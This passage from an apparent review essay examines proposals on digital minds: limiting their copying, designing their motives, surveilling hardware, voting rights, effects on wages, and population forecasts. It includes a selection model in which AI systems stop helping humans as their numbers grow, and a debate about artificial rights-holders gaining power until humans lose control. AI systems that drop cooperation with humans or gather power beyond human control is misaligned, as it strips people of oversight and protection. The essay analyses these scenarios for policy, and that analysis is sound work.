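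Choosing digital minds' motives could also protect humans. Shulman and Bostrom think that humans might do very well with as little as 0.01% of the resources of a world made rich by digital minds, provided that nobody later took it from them. They mention creating a supermajority of contented digital minds who want to uphold this arrangement. They acknowledge that designing a child's wishes this way would trouble many people, but point out that programmers have no natural default and must give a mind some preferences.

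*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* is more doubtful. Its main example is Emma, an emulation that an imaginary company trains to be safe and useful. The company cannot write in her values from the start, so it manipulates her over a long period to shape them, and any consent she gives at the end cannot cover the process that produced it. Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion also has a political difficulty that they do not address. A supermajority designed to protect human privileges is a mass-produced bloc of voters, and a society that bans such blocs would have to explain why it allows this one.

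### Looking inside private computers

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that to enforce these rules, society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of running a digital mind, including by monitoring privately owned computers. They also propose something like child protective services for digital minds, since owners could mistreat them unseen. Regulators might even have to monitor an AI's private thoughts, in case it creates and mistreats minds there.

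The loss of privacy would be severe. Searching a person's computer can expose letters, medical records and business secrets, but searching the hardware that runs a digital mind can expose everything it thinks. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* compares the constant monitoring of Emma to life under an extreme totalitarian regime. A policy meant partly to protect digital minds could subject all of them to surveillance that few humans would tolerate.

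Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its code could be public, so that anyone could check how it worked. They acknowledge that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. The inspector would reduce leaks, but a government able to search every machine for illegal copies could also search for dissidents. The state would still decide what counted as a crime, and Bostrom and Shulman expect that laws on wages, gambling and drugs might also apply to activity inside computers.

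Much of the policy could work without such searches. The state hands out votes and benefits, so it could refuse them to any mind not on a public register, provided it could stop one mind from registering many times. This would protect elections and the budget, but leave unregistered minds with no vote or support. It would not stop cruelty, because an owner who mistreats minds has a strong reason to keep them off the register.

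## Objections, rival proposals and forecasts since the chapter

Hanson comes closest among the later critics to answering the chapter directly. He argues against limits on the reproduction of digital minds but does not name Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn. Most other writers addressed separate questions about wages, legal personhood or the number of minds to expect, and their answers support or weaken particular steps of the chapter's argument.

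### Should anyone limit copying?

Hanson thinks the world's dominant culture is decaying, because few rival cultures remain and little pressure weeds out habits that fail. If nothing big changes, he expects world population to start falling within a few decades and innovation to stall. Within a few centuries, he expects small fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), whose populations have long doubled every twenty years, to take over. He argues that digital minds could prevent this. If people could create them whenever it was profitable, and the minds were free to try different jobs and ways of living, their cultures would compete hard and the ones that worked would spread.

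So Hanson sees the Malthusian outcome that the chapter wants to avoid as the cure. He thinks that keeping digital minds servile to humans and tied to human culture looks a lot like slavery, and he doesn't trust governments to manage limits on reproduction well. He already doubted that the world could coordinate on such limits at all.

Even if Hanson is right about culture, he may need less copying than he asks for. The chapter's proposal would let population grow as fast as output. If output grew at 3% a year, the population could double every 23 years, which is nearly the Amish rate. At the 45% a year in Hanson's model of a machine economy, it could double in under two years, and cultures could still compete for shares of that growth. The charge of slavery has force against a law that dictates what digital minds may want or whom they must serve, but much less against a law that makes parents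 set money aside for each child. Hanson's distrust of governments is harder to answer, since a badly run quota could be worse than none, and the chapter gives little reason to expect a well-run one.

Hanson also needs competition to favour cultures worth having, which Bostrom doubted in 2004. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study a narrower version of this problem: when would natural selection favour AI systems that help humans at some cost to their own spread? In their model, a failure occasionally hits every copy in an AI family at once, for instance through a fault in shared software. Humans then help copies to recover, and favour those that have been useful. Helping humans therefore works like insurance, which costs something in normal times and pays out after a disaster. If humans can always tell which systems helped, and reward them only after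 failures, selection favours this much helping:

share of activity that helps humans = p/c − (1 − p) × hN/H

Here p is the chance of a failure in each AI generation, and c is the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping. N is the number of AI systems, h is each system's ability to recover without humans, and H is the total help that humans can give. With p at 5% and c at 10%, the share is about a half while AI systems are few. It falls as their number grows, because the same human help is divided among more systems. It reaches zero once the systems' combined ability to recover without humans, Nh, is slightly more than half of H.

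If AI systems can keep multiplying without human help, they eventually pass that point permanently. Population growth can therefore remove the incentive to help humans even if no system becomes more capable. The chapter doesn't give this reason for limiting numbers, which holds whether or not any AI has moral status. But Lo and Zhao count units of computing power rather than minds, and they don't test a cap. They also find that good behaviour established by restrictions can erode after the restrictions end, so a temporary cap might achieve little. Hanson could accept the whole model without favouring a cap, because he regards digital minds as descendants who should be free to go their own way.

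The Malthusian case for limits came up again in an online debate about giving AI agents legal freedoms, such as owning property. One critic warned that even a few rights would soon produce a flood of artificial rights-holders, who would press for more until they had the vote and humans had lost control. The critic thought it safer to give them no rights, and perhaps not to create such agents at all. A defender of the freedoms replied that human population growth would cause the same problem more slowly, since growth of 1% a year would multiply the population by more than 10^43 in 10,000 years. The defender suggested that societies could cap both populations or rely on prices. As land and energy became scarce, another mind would cost more to run and fewer people would want to create one. The critic answered that creators would leave much of the long-run cost to everyone else.

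The critic is right wherever a new mind can claim public money or a vote. Where it can claim neither and pays the market price for its electricity, prices would stop population growth, but only once incomes had fallen to subsistence, so property rights can protect public funds without preventing a Malthusian outcome.

### Human wages and digital wages

Hanson tied a worker's pay to the cost of a computer that could do the same job. Economists writing in 2025 mostly kept a similar link but disagreed about whether humans could live on the resulting pay.

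Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers at every task. Barnett concedes that new machines and inventions could offset a flood of new workers at first. In the long run his argument depends on inputs that nobody can make more of, such as land:

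Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Output Y depends on technology A, workers L, capital K and land W. If workers and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay fixed, the wage changes by a factor of n^(−c).

How much this matters depends on c, land's share of income. At an illustrative 5%, each doubling of workers and capital lowers wages by about 3.4%, which a 3.5% improvement in technology would offset. Without any improvement, wages would take 78 doublings to fall 15-fold, compared with 13 if capital were fixed too and labour's exponent were 0.7. This fits Barnett's view that wages could well hold up for many years. He expects them to fall eventually because technology can't improve for ever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would raise productivity about 10^129-fold, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wages could also fall much sooner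 than the 5% figure suggests if little can replace land or energy, because their share of income would rise as they became scarcer.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about human pay. He assumes that computers can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Firms then automate all the work that growth depends on, and human workers can earn at most the value of the computing power they save:

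maximum wage = A × computing power needed to do the person's work

In this equation, A is the extra output from one more unit of computing power. It settles at a positive level because computing power can produce everything the economy needs to grow and never runs out of uses. In Hanson's model, the price of computing keeps falling, and wages fall with it. In Restrepo's model, wages level off while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

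Restrepo also argues that total wages would stay at least as high as before AGI. A small group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If they earned less outside the zone than they could produce in it, moving them there would raise the economy's output, which is impossible in a market that already uses everyone efficiently. The argument fails if the zone needs farmland or electricity that data centres will pay more for. Restrepo accepts this, and Barnett worries about this case. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, but that would help farmers who own their land, not those who rent it. Higher total wages also don't protect every worker, because pay for a skill drops at once when computers suddenly master the last task that required it.

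Restrepo treats AI as equipment. In his model, as in Hanson's, a digital mind that rented its own hardware would have nothing left after paying the rent. If some AI consisted of digital minds with moral status, humans could therefore earn more than they do today while every digital worker lived at subsistence. The hopeful result for human wages does not resolve the chapter's worry about digital workers.

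Wages could be good today even if the danger were near. According to *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, wages would probably rise until automation crossed a threshold, then suddenly collapse. Before the threshold, the tasks that still need people limit output, which makes workers valuable. The collapse may still be far off. In the most extreme case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a set of projections by the AI company Anthropic, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 and pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% below its path without AI, while pay in other jobs grows faster than it would without AI. That would hurt office workers, but their pay would remain far above subsistence.

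Low wages would not necessarily make humans poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse. Like Hanson, they point to income from investments. For people who own nothing, Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns. Either scheme would need a limit on the number of claimants.

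### Who counts as a voter

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that digital beings with moral standing should probably have political representation, but warns that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever beings copied themselves fastest. It is also unclear what counts as an instance. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, imagines one model on one cluster of chips that talks to people as a hundred different virtual friends. This system could count as one voter or a hundred. A company could add voters by opening new accounts, without buying more chips, if each character counts, or by spreading the same work over smaller clusters if each cluster counts. Splitting a vote among copies would stop later copies from adding votes, but someone would still have to decide how many votes the original system had.

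Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that such puzzles call for new political principles. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's view that people have reason to accept rules of justice when they are roughly equal in power, share limited resources and need to cooperate. A person who can copy itself, survive indefinitely and live on electricity may not meet those conditions. Its claims would be as valid as a human's, but it might need different things. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons might live under separate constitutions, with something like international law between them, and whether individuals could choose to switch.

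Separate constitutions would protect human elections, because a billion new artificial citizens would add no votes to them. But the two groups would still have to bargain over the land and power supply they shared. If bargaining power depended on population, copying would again be a way to gain influence. If each side had a fixed weight, the result would be vote splitting on a larger scale, because every new artificial citizen would reduce the influence of the other artificial citizens.

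*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that disenfranchising humanlike AI would wrong it. This is a strong objection to one option in the chapter's trilemma, denying equal votes to some persons. It is also a reason to limit reproduction, since a society that did so could give every digital person an equal vote without letting anyone gain a majority by making copies. The society would have to agree on the limit first, because a large population of copies that already had votes could repeal it. The paper goes further and concludes that developers should delay creating humanlike AI until someone has resolved the ethical problems. Such systems would cost far more to develop than to run, so their makers could profit by selling copies in bulk soon after finishing the first.

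Lawmakers have so far leaned towards denying AI legal personhood. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen US states have considered bills to do this since 2022. Idaho and Utah have enacted bans, but neither limits copying, and no country appears to have a law that does. A ban on personhood prevents copies from voting, but it does not protect human wages or any digital minds that employers mistreat. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, endorsed by a range of political and civil organisations, also opposes designing AI systems that would deserve personhood. As a population policy, this would be the strictest possible, since it would allow no such systems at all.

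### How many digital minds, and how soon?

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to consider only systems whose capacity to be benefited or harmed was at least roughly equal to a human's. The median participant gave a 20% chance that someone would create such a system by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. In a larger survey that Caviola and Saad cite, AI researchers also gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050.

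Participants then assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040 and estimated how fast the total capacity for welfare would grow. The last column below shows their median answers converted into doubling times.

| Combined welfare capacity equal to | Median years after the first digital mind | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | n/a |
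| 1 million humans | 2 | about 5 weeks |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | about 3.6 months |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | about 6 months |

If growth is anything like this fast, a legislature that waits for the first digital mind before debating population policy will probably be too late. Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan. But participants disagreed more widely than the medians suggest. Among those who thought the total would ever match a billion humans, the average wait was 89 years. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably contained too many people who already took digital minds seriously. Overall, participants leaned slightly towards thinking that a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good.

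Respondents expected fast growth partly because the computers that trained the first digital mind could run many copies of it. Weak demand, energy shortages and government bans could slow growth. Hardware estimates do little to narrow the range of forecasts. One calculation in the responses assumes that a digital mind needs 10^15 operations a second, about the same as a brain, so a trillion of them would need 10^27. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21, citing an estimate for early 2023, which would be enough for a million such minds. But he puts the brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and at that rate the same hardware could run only 1,000 to 100,000 minds.

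Shiller avoids the question of experience and counts AI systems that look like minds. He uses five observable traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. A system need not have them all. Some of his analyses also score each trait from 1 to 3, and grade the system by the square of the total:

degree of mindedness = (total score)² ÷ 225

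He squares the total because he thinks the traits matter more in combination. A total of 10 gives 44%, and a total of 7 gives 22%.

Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways, from likely demand for different products and from trends in AI chips. In his summary, he says there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but in the abstract he gives only hundreds of millions by 2050. Both forecasts are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

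The kinds of digital minds matter as much as their total number. In Shiller's median case, most are virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters, and demand limits their number more than computing power does. A population tied to the number of human customers would not keep growing until its members could barely pay for their hardware. But his average across all scenarios depends heavily on unlikely ones with enormous numbers of simulated people or replacements for office workers. The chapter's wage argument applies mainly to those replacements, so for wages, population policy looks more like a precaution against an unlikely but very large population than a response to the most likely one. The concern about voting doesn't require such a large population, because a few hundred million virtual friends could overwhelm an election if they ever got the vote.

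Neither study can establish how many of these systems would have moral status. Caviola and Saad report people's beliefs about future experience, and agreement among those people would not show that any machine feels anything. Shiller's count could include an appealing companion that feels nothing and omit a system that suffers but has no personality. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe artificial persons who need not be sentient. Shiller's count could include those who are not, but Caviola and Saad's total would exclude them. A government would have to decide which of these systems matter morally before using either total to set a quota or allocate votes.
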